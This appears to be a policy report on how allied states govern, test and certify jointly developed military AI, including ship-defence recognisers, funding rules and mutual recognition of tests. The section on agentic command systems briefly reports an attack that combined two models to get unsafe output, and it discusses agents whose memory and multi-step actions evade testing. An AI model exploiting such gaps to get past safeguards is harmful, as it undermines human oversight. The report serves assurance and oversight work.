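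Suppose tests show that in haze the recogniser mistakes one fishing boat in five for an attack craft. A knows this, and knows that B is about to use the system in veto mode in a hazy strait full of fishing boats. A sends B target data anyway, hoping only to protect B's ship. A is in serious legal danger if knowledge is enough, but not if the law requires A to have wanted B to attack unlawfully. On Moynihan's view, the answer depends on whether an unlawful attack was virtually certain or merely likely.

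The middle position seems the best guide for designers. A pure intent test would excuse almost any supplier that claimed a good motive, while a loose knowledge test could make every ally responsible for risks that come with all weapons. Partners also have to consider common Article 1, which the ICRC reads as forbidding a state to assist violations knowingly, whatever its intentions. The United States rejects so broad a reading, so an Australian or Italian lawyer may refuse to send help that an American lawyer would allow.

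### A model, training data, target data and an update

The partners will give each other several kinds of help, and the supplier will know more about how some kinds will be used than others. If A gives B a trained model two years before a war, A knows the model's general purpose but not which attacks B will use it for. Knowing only that B might misuse the model is unlikely to make A responsible under Article 16. A is more likely to be responsible if it keeps supporting the model after credible reports that B uses it to attack fishing boats.

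**Training data** is usually even further from the attack, and its effect is harder to trace. A might supply 8,000 images knowing that almost none show civilian boats. If A tells B about the gap and B ignores it, B is at fault. If A hides the gap, B may reasonably trust the recogniser and break no law when it fails. Article 16 might then not apply to A, because B committed no wrongful act, even though A's silence caused the harm. The programme agreement should therefore require partners to disclose known gaps in their data and make partners answerable to one another if they hide any.

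Sharing live target data carries the most legal risk. A may know the target, the time and the mode of B's launcher, and B may fire within seconds of receiving the position. If A's screen also shows a lifeboat beside the target, A can hardly claim not to have known about it. A's conduct may also be unlawful in its own right if its officer helps choose the target, so A's lawyers cannot treat every shared engagement as B's attack alone.

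Whether a software update is lawful help depends on what it does and when it arrives. Suppose B has already attacked fishing boats unlawfully. If A sends an update that makes the recogniser better at identifying fishing boats, it helps B comply with the law. If A instead extends the system's range and leaves the fault in place, it contributes to further attacks, knowing more than it did when it delivered the original model. Withholding a repair is harder to classify. In its 2007 genocide judgment, the court said that complicity always requires some positive action, so merely failing to send a patch may fall outside Article 16. That failure could still breach a promise in the programme agreement or, on some readings, the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law.

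A partner that deliberately avoids learning how the others use the system is poorly protected, since many lawyers treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. It also deprives the engineers of reports they need to fix faults. It is safer to send a list of known limits with each model, record who received the list, and agree on what will make a supplier suspend its help.

### The Convention on Cluster Munitions

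Allies have already had to write a rule for fighting beside a partner that uses a weapon they have renounced. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its parties to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer these weapons. The same seven partner governments are parties to both this convention and Additional Protocol I, and the United States is party to neither.

The convention also forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what it prohibits, which matters in alliances with states outside it, according to background information from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026). Article 16 would not cover an ally that helped American forces use these weapons, because the convention does not bind the United States and American use therefore does not breach it. The separate ban on assistance does cover such help, but on its own it could have made joint operations with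 American forces very difficult.

Article 21(3) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows parties, despite Article 1, to take part in military cooperation and operations with outside states that might do things the convention prohibits. Article 21(4) still bars a party from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using cluster munitions itself, and from expressly requesting their use when the choice of munition is within its exclusive control. Parties must also urge outside states to join the convention and do their best to discourage them from using the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2011) described these duties toward outside states as undisputed.

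A British officer may therefore serve in an American-led headquarters even if American aircraft might drop cluster munitions, but may not ask for them when the choice of munitions is Britain's alone. Article 21 does not specify whether the officer may refuel an aircraft carrying them, or send it a target knowing it will drop them.

Human Rights Watch (2010) argued for a narrow reading of Article 21, which permits cooperation only where it does not assist a prohibited act. The Monitor (2011), a research project on these weapons, added that the convention cannot sensibly require parties to discourage use and also let them encourage it. On the broad reading, the ban on assistance does not apply during joint operations. The wording partly supports this view, because paragraph 3 begins by setting Article 1 aside and paragraph 4 lists only a few forbidden acts.

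The parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have not settled what assistance it forbids in joint operations. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a few parties opposed a declaration condemning all use of the weapons because they considered it incompatible with their right to take part in such operations. In June 2025 a British parliamentarian asked whether the government was certain that the narrow reading was wrong, according to Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that most parties and signatories take a broad view of forbidden assistance on related questions such as investment in producers, but a small number disagree.

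Partners in an AI programme can borrow the form of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. They could agree that partner A may sail with partner B while B uses veto mode, but that A's officers may not order its use. To avoid the article's main gap, they should also decide whether A may take steps in between, such as sending B a target or asking B to defend A's ship. They need a procedure for changes in treaty duties, because a partner can leave a treaty during a programme. Humanity & Inclusion reported that Lithuania's withdrawal from the convention took effect in March 2025.

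### Where the comparison with AI fails

A cluster munition has a technical definition, and an inspector can identify one before it leaves the depot. Veto mode, by contrast, may be one line in a configuration file, and an officer on A's ship may be unable to see which mode B has selected. No treaty bans veto mode, so A's objection to it will often rest on doctrine rather than law, unlike the objection to cluster munitions.

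Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions covers joint military operations. It does not let a party develop cluster munitions, even with an ally that may lawfully use them. The partners in a joint AI programme have all paid for the same software, and A's engineers may have helped to write the veto mode that A forbids. If a later treaty banned such a mode and copied the convention's ban on developing and assisting, A could not rely on a clause like Article 21 to keep working on it for B.

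The phrase "exclusive control" would also cause problems. An officer who asks for air support may or may not choose the bomb. In a networked defence, A's captain may ask only for protection, and software may then assign the target to B's launcher because it is closest. The request has then led to an engagement in veto mode, although nobody expressly asked for that mode. An AI version of the clause would have to cover the software's rules for assigning targets as well as officers' requests.

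### The European Defence Fund's exclusion

The European Union attaches a rule on human control to its funding for joint development. Its European Defence Fund has about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027 and normally supports groups of at least three organisations from three different countries. France, Germany, Italy and Spain belong to the EU. Some countries outside it can take part as associates, but Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States cannot.

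Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over which people they select and attack. It still allows funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". The article separately bars funding for weapons that international law already prohibits. Turek's *The European Defence Fund* (2024) calls the regulation the first binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

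The exclusion is narrow. The ship-defence system would probably qualify for funding because it fires at drones, and it might also count as a defensive countermeasure. A drone that targeted soldiers without any human influence over its choice of targets would not qualify. A drone that targeted tanks is a harder case, since tanks have crews but the software would be looking for vehicles.

The word "possibility" narrows the rule further, because meaningful control is possible for any weapon with a workable approval mode, even if its owner never intends to use that mode. The regulation does not define meaningful human control, so France and Germany could also disagree about whether limits set before launch are enough. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, eligibility should follow developments in international law, which would let the fund exclude more weapons if states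 agreed to ban them.

The European Commission checks the ethics of proposals before it signs a funding agreement, starting from the applicants' self-assessments. Independent experts help, and the Commission must reject proposals it finds ethically unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a network that campaigns against the arms trade, dismissed the self-assessments as a box-ticking exercise. The experts do guard against this, but they review proposals at a stage when the displays, training data and timing that determine human control may not yet exist.

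The rule also applies only to the fund's money. A government could use its own money to pay for an excluded weapon or to remove the approval mode from a system that the fund had supported. The exclusion will lapse with the fund at the end of 2027 unless a successor repeats it.

A funding condition is easier to enforce than a declaration because the partners can withhold the next payment. A joint programme could improve on the European Defence Fund's condition by tying payments to tests, such as whether operators finish their checks in a two-drone attack. It could also keep the condition in force after delivery. The Fund already requires repayment if recipients transfer ownership of results outside the participating countries contrary to the EU's security interests. Partners could likewise demand repayment from a member that removed an agreed human control.

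## How much evidence of safety is enough

C's government wants to know how often the ship-defence system mislabels crewed aircraft as drones, because on C's ship the drone label lets the system fire without human approval. Suppose testers fly helicopters and light aircraft past the sensors 300 times and the system labels every one correctly. Whether 300 passes are enough depends on what the partners claim the passes prove, so the partners need to write that claim down first.

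### A short assurance case

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument for why test results support a claim about the system in service. Teams can easily leave out the argument, because many good results look convincing without one. A short case for C's ship, with made-up figures, might look like this.

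| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system labels fewer than 1 in 100 crewed aircraft as drones |
| Operating conditions | C's coastal waters, by day, in clear weather or haze, with software version 4 |
| Hazards | The system fires at a crewed aircraft, lets an attacking drone through, or drops debris on a fishing boat |
| Evidence | 300 passes by crewed aircraft with the launcher disabled, 270 in clear weather and 30 in haze, and no wrong labels |
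| Argument | The aircraft types, heights and directions match those that C's ships meet |
| Remaining doubt | Few passes in haze, and no drones built to look like helicopters |

The claim and evidence here cover only the first hazard, and a full case would need a claim for each. Reducing one hazard can also increase another. Engineers can make the system require more evidence before it classifies an object as a drone, which protects helicopters, but operators then have to judge more real drones themselves, and more of those drones may get through.

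A and B could both reuse the 300 passes, but A would have to add evidence about its operators, and B would need evidence from its own strait.

### What 300 trials can show

Let p be the true share of crewed aircraft that the system mislabels. If the trials are independent, the chance of n correct labels in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

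(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the system passes every trial, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 passes, the bound is about 1 per cent. If the system mislabelled more than 1 per cent of crewed aircraft, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would produce 300 correct labels in a row. The true rate may be far lower, but C can't claim that from these trials alone. A single wrong label in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and C would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

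If B also flies 300 passes without a mistake, the partners can combine the 600 passes and claim a bound of 0.5 per cent, but only if both sets of trials represent the same conditions. If B's strait has different aircraft, light and weather, each navy has 300 relevant trials and a bound of 1 per cent for its own waters.

C has the same problem with haze. Its 30 hazy passes support only a bound of about 10 per cent on the error rate, however many passes it flew in clear weather. A system that mislabelled one crewed aircraft in twenty in haze would have about a one in five chance of getting through 30 hazy passes without a mistake. To support a bound of 1 per cent, C could fly 270 more passes in haze, or it could limit the claim to clear weather and require approval for every target in haze. The second option would take only 30 more passes, all in clear weather.

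The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers fly the 300 passes over 30 days, ten a day. Passes on the same day share the same light, sea and aircraft, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the usual correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent passes and a bound of roughly 5.5 per cent. Spreading the same number of passes over more days and more aircraft would give C better evidence.

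### Enemies, related failures and updates

Random tests can understate the failure rate in battle, because an enemy chooses its approaches deliberately. Suppose the system mistakes an attacking drone for a light aircraft on one approach in a thousand, when the drone flies low with the sun directly behind it. A series of 300 random approaches has about a three in four chance of missing this flaw. An enemy who discovers it can use that approach in every attack, so a failure rate of 0.1 per cent in testing can rise to close to 100 per cent in battle.

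Related failures weaken A's case in particular. Haze that makes the recogniser mislabel aircraft also blurs the picture on the operator's screen. If the recogniser mislabels 1 per cent of crewed aircraft and operators overlook 10 per cent of wrong labels, A might multiply the two and claim a combined rate of 0.1 per cent. But if operators overlook 60 per cent of wrong labels in haze, the combined rate there is 0.6 per cent, even if the recogniser does no worse than usual. Adding a second ship to check the label does not help much if it runs the same recogniser.

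Test results for one version of the software do not automatically apply to the next. The 300 passes were for version 4, and C can apply them to version 5 only if engineers can show that the change does not affect how the system labels crewed aircraft. A short retest may not reveal a new fault. If version 5 mislabels 3 per cent of crewed aircraft, it still has a 40 per cent chance of passing all 30 trials in a retest. Ships running the same version number can also have different software, for example if engineers compress the model to fit an older computer on A's ships.

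### What simulation, stress tests and monitoring add

A simulator can run 30,000 approaches, including ones too dangerous to fly, in less time than a range needs for 300. If the simulated system makes no mistakes, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.01 per cent on its error rate, but that bound applies only inside the simulator. To apply it at sea, testers have to show that simulated haze affects the recogniser the same way real haze does, for example by recreating the 30 real passes in the simulator and comparing the confidence scores.

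In a stress test, testers try to make the system fail, for example by painting a drone like a rescue helicopter, jamming a sensor or altering the training data. This reveals flaws that random trials would probably miss, and engineers can then fix them or exclude those conditions from the safety claim. The results do not give a failure rate for ordinary conditions, because testers chose the cases for their difficulty.

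The partners could gather evidence from real conditions by monitoring the recogniser on ordinary patrols, with the launcher disabled, and comparing its labels with the identity signals that most aircraft broadcast. Three ships that each met five crewed aircraft a day would collect 3,000 cases in 200 days, enough to put an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the error rate if the recogniser made no mistakes. However, the bound would be higher in practice because many of these cases would be the same scheduled flights, and peacetime patrols include no attacks. Monitoring can also show that conditions have changed since the tests, such as when a new type of helicopter starts flying from a local airport.

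Experts from rival countries have agreed on much of this. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarises nearly two years of unofficial talks among American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. They agreed on 22 practices. Test plans should specify how testers will validate simulations, especially where an enemy may try to deceive the system. Before a military moves a system to a new setting, it should identify and deal with the hazards there. B would skip this step if it relied on C's passes. The experts also wanted testers to assess both the whole system and its parts.

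The list is useful to the partners because engineers in an allied programme are unlikely to object to practices that Chinese and American experts could both endorse. However, it does not bind any government or set failure rates.

### Who judges the evidence

Four groups judge the system, and they ask different questions about the same 300 passes. The developers' engineers test it to find and fix faults. US Department of Defense guidance for this stage includes *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which recommends testing how people and the system work together early enough to avoid costly redesign, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers systems with little or no operator involvement.

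Operational testers then check whether ordinary crews can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. A recogniser can meet its technical target and still fail this test, perhaps because glare on the bridge hides the label. CNAS (2025) noted in a report on American testing that technical measures of a system's parts may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

Lawyers carry out the weapons review. Finally, a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Richard and colleagues separate this decision from testing because the official also weighs military need, cost and schedule, and usually works outside the test organisation. C's minister could reasonably accept a 1 per cent bound during a war and refuse it for peacetime patrols, even with the same evidence. If a project manager who is already a year late both assesses the test results and decides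 whether to accept the risk, the schedule may influence how they read the results.

### American and British procedures

The American military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, was issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Engineers list each hazard, grade how severe and how likely an accident would be, and look up the risk level in a table. An accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic". The standard's example probabilities cover a system's whole life. Suppose each ship meets ten crewed aircraft over its life while the launcher is active, and every wrong label leads to a shot. A mislabelling rate of 1 per cent then gives each ship nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one accident. Under the standard, that likelihood is "probable" and the risk is "high".

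To reach the grade "remote", the chance over the ship's life must fall below 0.1 per cent, or about 0.01 per cent for each aircraft. Showing this through trials alone would take about 30,000 passes without a failure. The risk would then still be "serious", the second-highest of the four levels. In American practice, the acquisition chief of a military service accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and a programme manager accepts the rest. The standard also requires user representatives to agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

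MIL-STD-882E calls for more safety work on software that can cause an accident without a person completing the command. A system that acts unless a person vetoes it would therefore probably need more analysis, including a code review, than one that waits for approval. The code review would reveal little about a learned recogniser, though, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training.

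The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) fills some of this gap for operational testing. It divides data into four sets. Developers use the first to train the model and the second to adjust it, and they share the third with testers. Only the testers see the fourth, which must include both ordinary and unfamiliar cases. This stops developers from tuning the model to the final test. In a joint programme, A, B and C could each keep a secret set from their own waters, so none would have to trust another's test.

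The manual also requires a plan for monitoring the system in service and criteria for when to retest it. But it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until methods for testing them mature.

American test policy may soon change. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, including that programmes involve testers earlier and test in repeated cycles. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, but by August 2026 neither it nor the services had carried out any of the 13, according to a letter from members of Congress to the defence secretary (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

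Britain relies more on a written argument. The 2007 edition of Defence Standard 00-56, which sets safety requirements for defence contractors, described a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The Ministry of Defence has since revised the standard, so contracts need to name the edition. British practice also requires reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. If a cheap receiver for aircraft identity signals would prevent half the wrong labels, Britain would expect to fit one even if the error rate was already below 1 per cent. MIL-STD-882E also calls for engineers to reduce risks, but within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so an American manager has more freedom to decline the receiver.

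For AI, Britain adds Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and in October 2025 the ministry still called it its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It covers legal compliance, human responsibility, reliability and assurance, according to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry. Italy and Japan could compare the toolkit's ratings with their own only if Britain shared it.

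### Japan's 2025 guideline

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's 2025 *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* sets out a sequence of reviews. The first checks whether the AI's output affects any destructive capability in the system. If it does not, as with software that predicts when an engine needs repair, the equipment is classed as low-risk and the project office mostly assesses its own work. The ship-defence system would not qualify as low-risk, even in approval mode, because its labels affect whether the launcher fires.

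Such a system undergoes a legal and policy review before the project begins. Under Requirement A, it must be capable of lawful use and must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement. It must also allow an appropriate level of human judgment within a responsible chain of command. If the concept fails, the ministry cancels development. If it passes, the ministry classifies the system as high-risk and also reviews the technology.

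The technical review applies Requirement B, which has seven parts:

- clear human responsibility
- operators who understand the system and do not rely on it too much
- fairness, including limits on bias in the data
- a record of the design that others can check
- reliability and validity
- safety mechanisms that reduce the risk of serious failure
- compliance with international and domestic law

Ministry reviewers with expertise in AI meet before milestones such as the start of the project, design approval, testing and entry into operation. They consult outside experts when necessary. They can therefore find problems while engineers can still change the sensors or the screens.

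The power to cancel is harder to use in a joint programme. Japan can stop its own project, but it can't stop Britain and Italy from continuing, and they may depend on Japan's money and engineers by the time it decides to stop. The three countries should get Japan's legal and policy verdict on the concept before they divide the work. The ministry decides case by case how to respond to projects that had already begun when the guideline appeared, so GCAP, which the three governments announced in 2022, may not go through every step.

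The Japanese guideline sets no failure rate and requires only that reliability stay at "acceptable levels". It applies to research and development, so Japan would need other rules for a recogniser that developers retrain after delivery. The ministry plans to revise the guideline as AI changes.

An appendix suggests checking Requirement B with the US Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of mostly open-source tools. The toolkit includes a nine-question test of how much operators trust a system, and software that detects when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. Some of the tools are poorly suited to weapons. For example, one fairness tool looks for differences by race and gender, whereas C would want to know whether the recogniser does worse on older helicopters. The American manual refers to the same toolkit, so the United States and Japan could use it to produce comparable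 results.

The American office behind the toolkit is short of staff. In February 2026, its responsible-AI division had filled three of ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon has since renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most details of the office's leadership from its website (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Japan can keep using the open-source tools, but it should save its own copies and not depend on the Pentagon to update the guidance.

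### American testing capacity

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), issued Manual 5000.101. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to the Office of Senator Warren. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. Posts for naval warfare, which would cover a ship-defence system, fell from 15 to 6 and then rose to 8.

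The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Its list includes only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a faster acquisition route, Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported. Some remaining staff oversee types of weapon they lack expertise in, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

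Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon says the cuts will save money. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. This is a warning about oversight and does not mean that any particular weapon is unsafe. An ally should still ask whether DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, oversees the joint system, and whether anyone who understands naval AI has read the results.

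The Pentagon has also stopped publishing the office's annual reports, although the experts in the CNAS dialogue had recommended that states release parts of their approach to testing military AI. A partner would normally receive results from its own programme directly, but it can no longer learn from new public reports about faults in similar American systems.

### Agentic command systems

Testing becomes much harder when partners move from a recogniser to AI agents, because an agent pursues a goal over many steps, chooses which sources and tools to use, and may remember what it did earlier. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. Agents built on language models would fall under the exclusion for generative AI in Manual 5000.101.

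Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. One is that a few cases can represent a larger class. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes sending a maintenance unit to another support area and, an hour before the main force attacks, moving away the unit that protects it. A tester who treated both moves as "unit reassignments" and checked only the first would miss the dangerous one.

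Agents also undermine the 3/n rule. An agent that remembers earlier trials may behave differently in later ones, so 300 trials are no longer 300 independent samples of the same system. Memory can also change its behaviour in service without any change to the software version. A new watch officer may inherit the agent's earlier guesses alongside real observations and be unable to tell them apart.

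Testing each agent separately does not show that a group of them is safe. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it points to a serious risk for coalitions. When another country's system joins a shared network, it brings its own rules and permissions, so the list of components that testers approved is immediately out of date.

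The paper infers these problems from how agents work and from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, without testing a command system. Many of the remedies it discusses come from preprints, and it leaves the assessment of human supervision to later research. Despite these limits, the manual excludes generative AI, which supports the paper's main conclusion that current methods cannot justify broad claims about such systems.

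The partners may still be able to support narrower claims. Suppose an agent assigns incoming drones to the launchers of A, B and C. The partners probably could not show that it always makes good assignments, but they could put a software gate, like the legal interlock that Blycha and colleagues propose, between the agent and the launchers. Testers could then examine the gate thoroughly without predicting everything the agent might propose. They would still need to test whether blocked assignments leave a ship undefended.

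Richard and colleagues also recommend giving evidence an expiry date and naming someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. For the assignment agent, the partners might let approval lapse after 90 days, or as soon as another country's system joins. Until then, they could keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, give it a sample of the inputs the deployed agent receives at sea, and investigate when the two agents' assignments begin to differ.

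## Shared standards and acceptance of a partner's tests

Three navies can connect their computers long before they agree on what the messages mean or trust one another's tests. Suppose B's ship sends A's ship the message "boat, hostile, 0.9". If it appears correctly on A's screen, the two systems are connected. But A's officers also need to know what B's software counts as hostile and how often a score of 0.9 is right. Even then, A's government may not let them act on the message until it has evidence that B's software is safe to rely on.

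Allies use the word "interoperability" for both shared standards and acceptance of a partner's tests, which makes it easy to mistake a successful connection for proof that a partner's system is safe.

### What STANAG 4586 fixes and leaves open

NATO's standard for controlling drones, STANAG 4586, deals mainly with how systems connect. It sets out a common design for the control station and the messages the station exchanges with the aircraft and with command networks. It also sets some requirements for the operator's screen. In NATO's draft of the third edition, the messages cover cameras, radar, communications relays and "stores", which include weapons. The current edition is NATO (2017), and partners should name the edition they use.

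The standard has five levels. At level 1, a force receives a drone's data indirectly, for example through the unit that owns it. According to GlobalSpec, a supplier of technical standards, a force at level 4 can control and monitor the drone, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. An officer on A's ship with a level 4 connection could therefore fly B's drone.

The standard does not settle whether that officer should. Its higher levels assume that the allies have already agreed how a unit other than the owner may operate the drone or its payload. The standard also does not specify how skilled the operators must be. Compliance alone, in the draft's words, "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". A command to a weapon would arrive in the right format even if no one had looked at the target. A separate guide covers how to check that control stations comply, but a station could pass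 every check while connected to a drone whose recogniser often mistakes helicopters for drones.

Countries can also accept the standard to different degrees. A NATO member that ratifies a STANAG agrees to implement it, and must record any departure from it as a reservation. STANAG 4586 lets members implement it "in whole or in part". A member has implemented the standard once it has issued instructions that all the equipment it buys of the kind the standard covers will comply, so drones it bought earlier may not comply.

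Suppose A and B have both ratified the standard, but A has implemented level 5, while B has implemented level 2 and entered a reservation about the weapon messages. A's officers cannot fly B's drones. Extra features can also cause problems. According to *U.S. Army UAS Interoperability*, the US Army's interface profiles combine control messages based on STANAG 4586 with private messages, and only people eligible for export-controlled material can obtain the profiles. Some functions may not work for an ally that has the NATO standard but not the profile.

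Australia and Japan are not NATO members, so AUKUS and GCAP would have to write the standard into their own agreements. The agreements could specify the edition, the level and any exceptions, and require each partner to show on a test bench that its equipment complies.

### The same words with different meanings

Even if every ally fully implemented an interface standard, their AI systems could still use the same labels differently. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, warned that national models could give a commander contradictory reports because each country labels its training images by its own conventions. Lynch wanted allies to agree on how they train and document models, how they attribute AI products, and which confidence thresholds are good enough for which uses, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced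 geospatial intel* (2026).

Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) reported that Lynch wanted one common AI model, but Breaking Defense quoted Lynch calling for common documentation instead. The difference matters because allies that all used one model would get consistent reports but also share its mistakes.

Test records would help the commander choose. Suppose A's model labels a vehicle as an air-defence launcher with a confidence of 0.9, and B's labels it as a lorry with a confidence of 0.8. If the records show that A's model is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 0.9, and B's is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 0.8, B's answer deserves more weight, though a commander without the records might follow the higher number. The records would be less useful if they came from a different region or season.

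In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 also included plans for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI. Both could make it easier for one country to accept another's tests. Authorities that arrange their evidence under the same six headings can compare it more quickly, and shared facilities would remove one reason for their results to differ.

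But the principles set no thresholds, so two allies could both endorse reliability with different error rates in mind. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* argues that NATO must be more open about the principles for its members to understand them in the same way. The German Marshall Fund (2026) expects allies to struggle to field interoperable systems without at least a baseline standard for specific military uses. A standard for recognising drones near ships could include an error rate and a test, but it would be much harder to write these for every military use of AI at once.

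### How aviation authorities recognise one another

Mutual recognition means that one state's authority accepts another's tests or certificates without repeating all the work. It is well developed in military aviation. Each country's military aviation authority is responsible for the airworthiness (fitness to fly safely) of that country's military aircraft. In 2008 European governments asked the European Defence Agency, an EU body, to set up a forum for these authorities, partly because partners in joint projects were duplicating one another's work.

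The forum wrote the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs), which follow the structure of civil aviation rules. *Harmonising and standardising military airworthiness in Europe* (Pittini and Kourousis, 2024) explains that the EMARs are voluntary, so a government may adopt all, some or none of them. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain have all adopted them, but through different national rules and institutions.

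Common rules do not show that two authorities apply them equally well. The European Defence Agency's *EMAD R* (2025) therefore sets out a 13-step procedure for checking, which comes down to four tasks:

1. The authorities agree on what they want to recognise. The one under assessment fills in a questionnaire, giving evidence of how it meets safety goals drawn from civil aviation manuals. The other studies the answers and then visits.
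2. The visitors list the goals that the other authority has not met. They may decide that a gap is harmless, ask for more evidence, accept a different way of meeting the goal, or plan extra checks of their own.
3. The visiting authority issues a certificate of recognition. If it wants to reuse documents for particular aircraft, an annex lists which ones it will accept and on what conditions. It still does the remaining certification work itself.
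4. The authorities review the arrangement, preferably every four years. Each must report significant changes, including a serious loss of qualified staff, and either can withdraw at any time.

The rule about staff would be useful in an AI programme. It would have required the United States to tell its partners about the staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office.

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Military Airworthiness Recognition (MMAR)* explains that recognition accredits another authority's processes but does not validate its conclusions about a specific aircraft. Recognition also does not assess the technical specification that the authority used, because that would take months and the procedure allows only three or four days. British project teams had often misunderstood these limits. Under the European procedure, a country that relies on a partner's certificate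 cannot hold the partner liable for it.

The Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *6.5 Recognition of other Aviation Authorities* describes how Australia makes these limits explicit with three tiers. The authority first uses about 200 questions to decide whether its foreign counterpart is competent. It may then accept particular kinds of approval, with conditions. Finally, the Australian unit that wants to use an approval must show that the approval suits the unit's purpose. The scheme mostly excludes explosive weapons, and the authority's *Aviation Authority Recognition Certificate* (2024) for Canada refers to the design of crewed aircraft. An armed drone might therefore be excluded on both counts.

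A country can specify what it accepts from each partner. For the F-35, a table from the Italian Ministry of Defence (2026) shows that Italy accepts reports, assessments and recommendations from the US Navy. Italy also accepts the US Air Force's type certificate, which approves the aircraft's design. The table's British entry for the F-35 concerns maintenance.

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) and NATO based their recognition procedures on the European one, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *MAA recognition*. Britain recognises the airworthiness authorities of some partners in joint AI programmes, according to the same body's *MAA Recognised Military Airworthiness Regulators* (2026). In August 2026 it renewed its recognition of Australia's authority until 2030. It recognised Italy's until June 2027 but had no entry for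 Japan's, so the GCAP partners may need to start a comparison that can take up to a year. Recognition of the US Army and Navy authorities was due to expire on 24 October 2026, so a partner should check that it has been renewed before relying on it.

### The Typhoon precedent

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain develop the Eurofighter Typhoon together. In late 2013 their ministers agreed that their process for introducing design changes could not keep up with the programme. *Benefits of Mutual Recognition in support of the Typhoon programme* (Robinson, 2016) reports that the programme's management agency proposed adopting the European rules for design and certification in full. A task force rejected this in favour of a narrower arrangement that let manufacturers classify changes as major or minor and approve the minor ones themselves. If one country certified a major change, the others could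 accept its work.

The four authorities signed the recognition certificates in January 2016, about two years after the first workshops. They had exchanged questionnaires in spring 2015 and visited one another between July and October.

The visits revealed differences that common rules would not have shown. In Britain, some officials responsible for delivering an aircraft project could also act for the airworthiness authority, for example by certifying minor modifications. The other three countries kept the project office and the authority separate, so their teams asked how Britain prevented a conflict of interest. Spain's authority relied on a commercially oriented public institute for technical expertise, according to the UK government's *Italian, German, Spanish and UK MAAs conduct Recognition* (2016). A partner that assessed only the authority could have overlooked the engineers whose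 judgement it was accepting.

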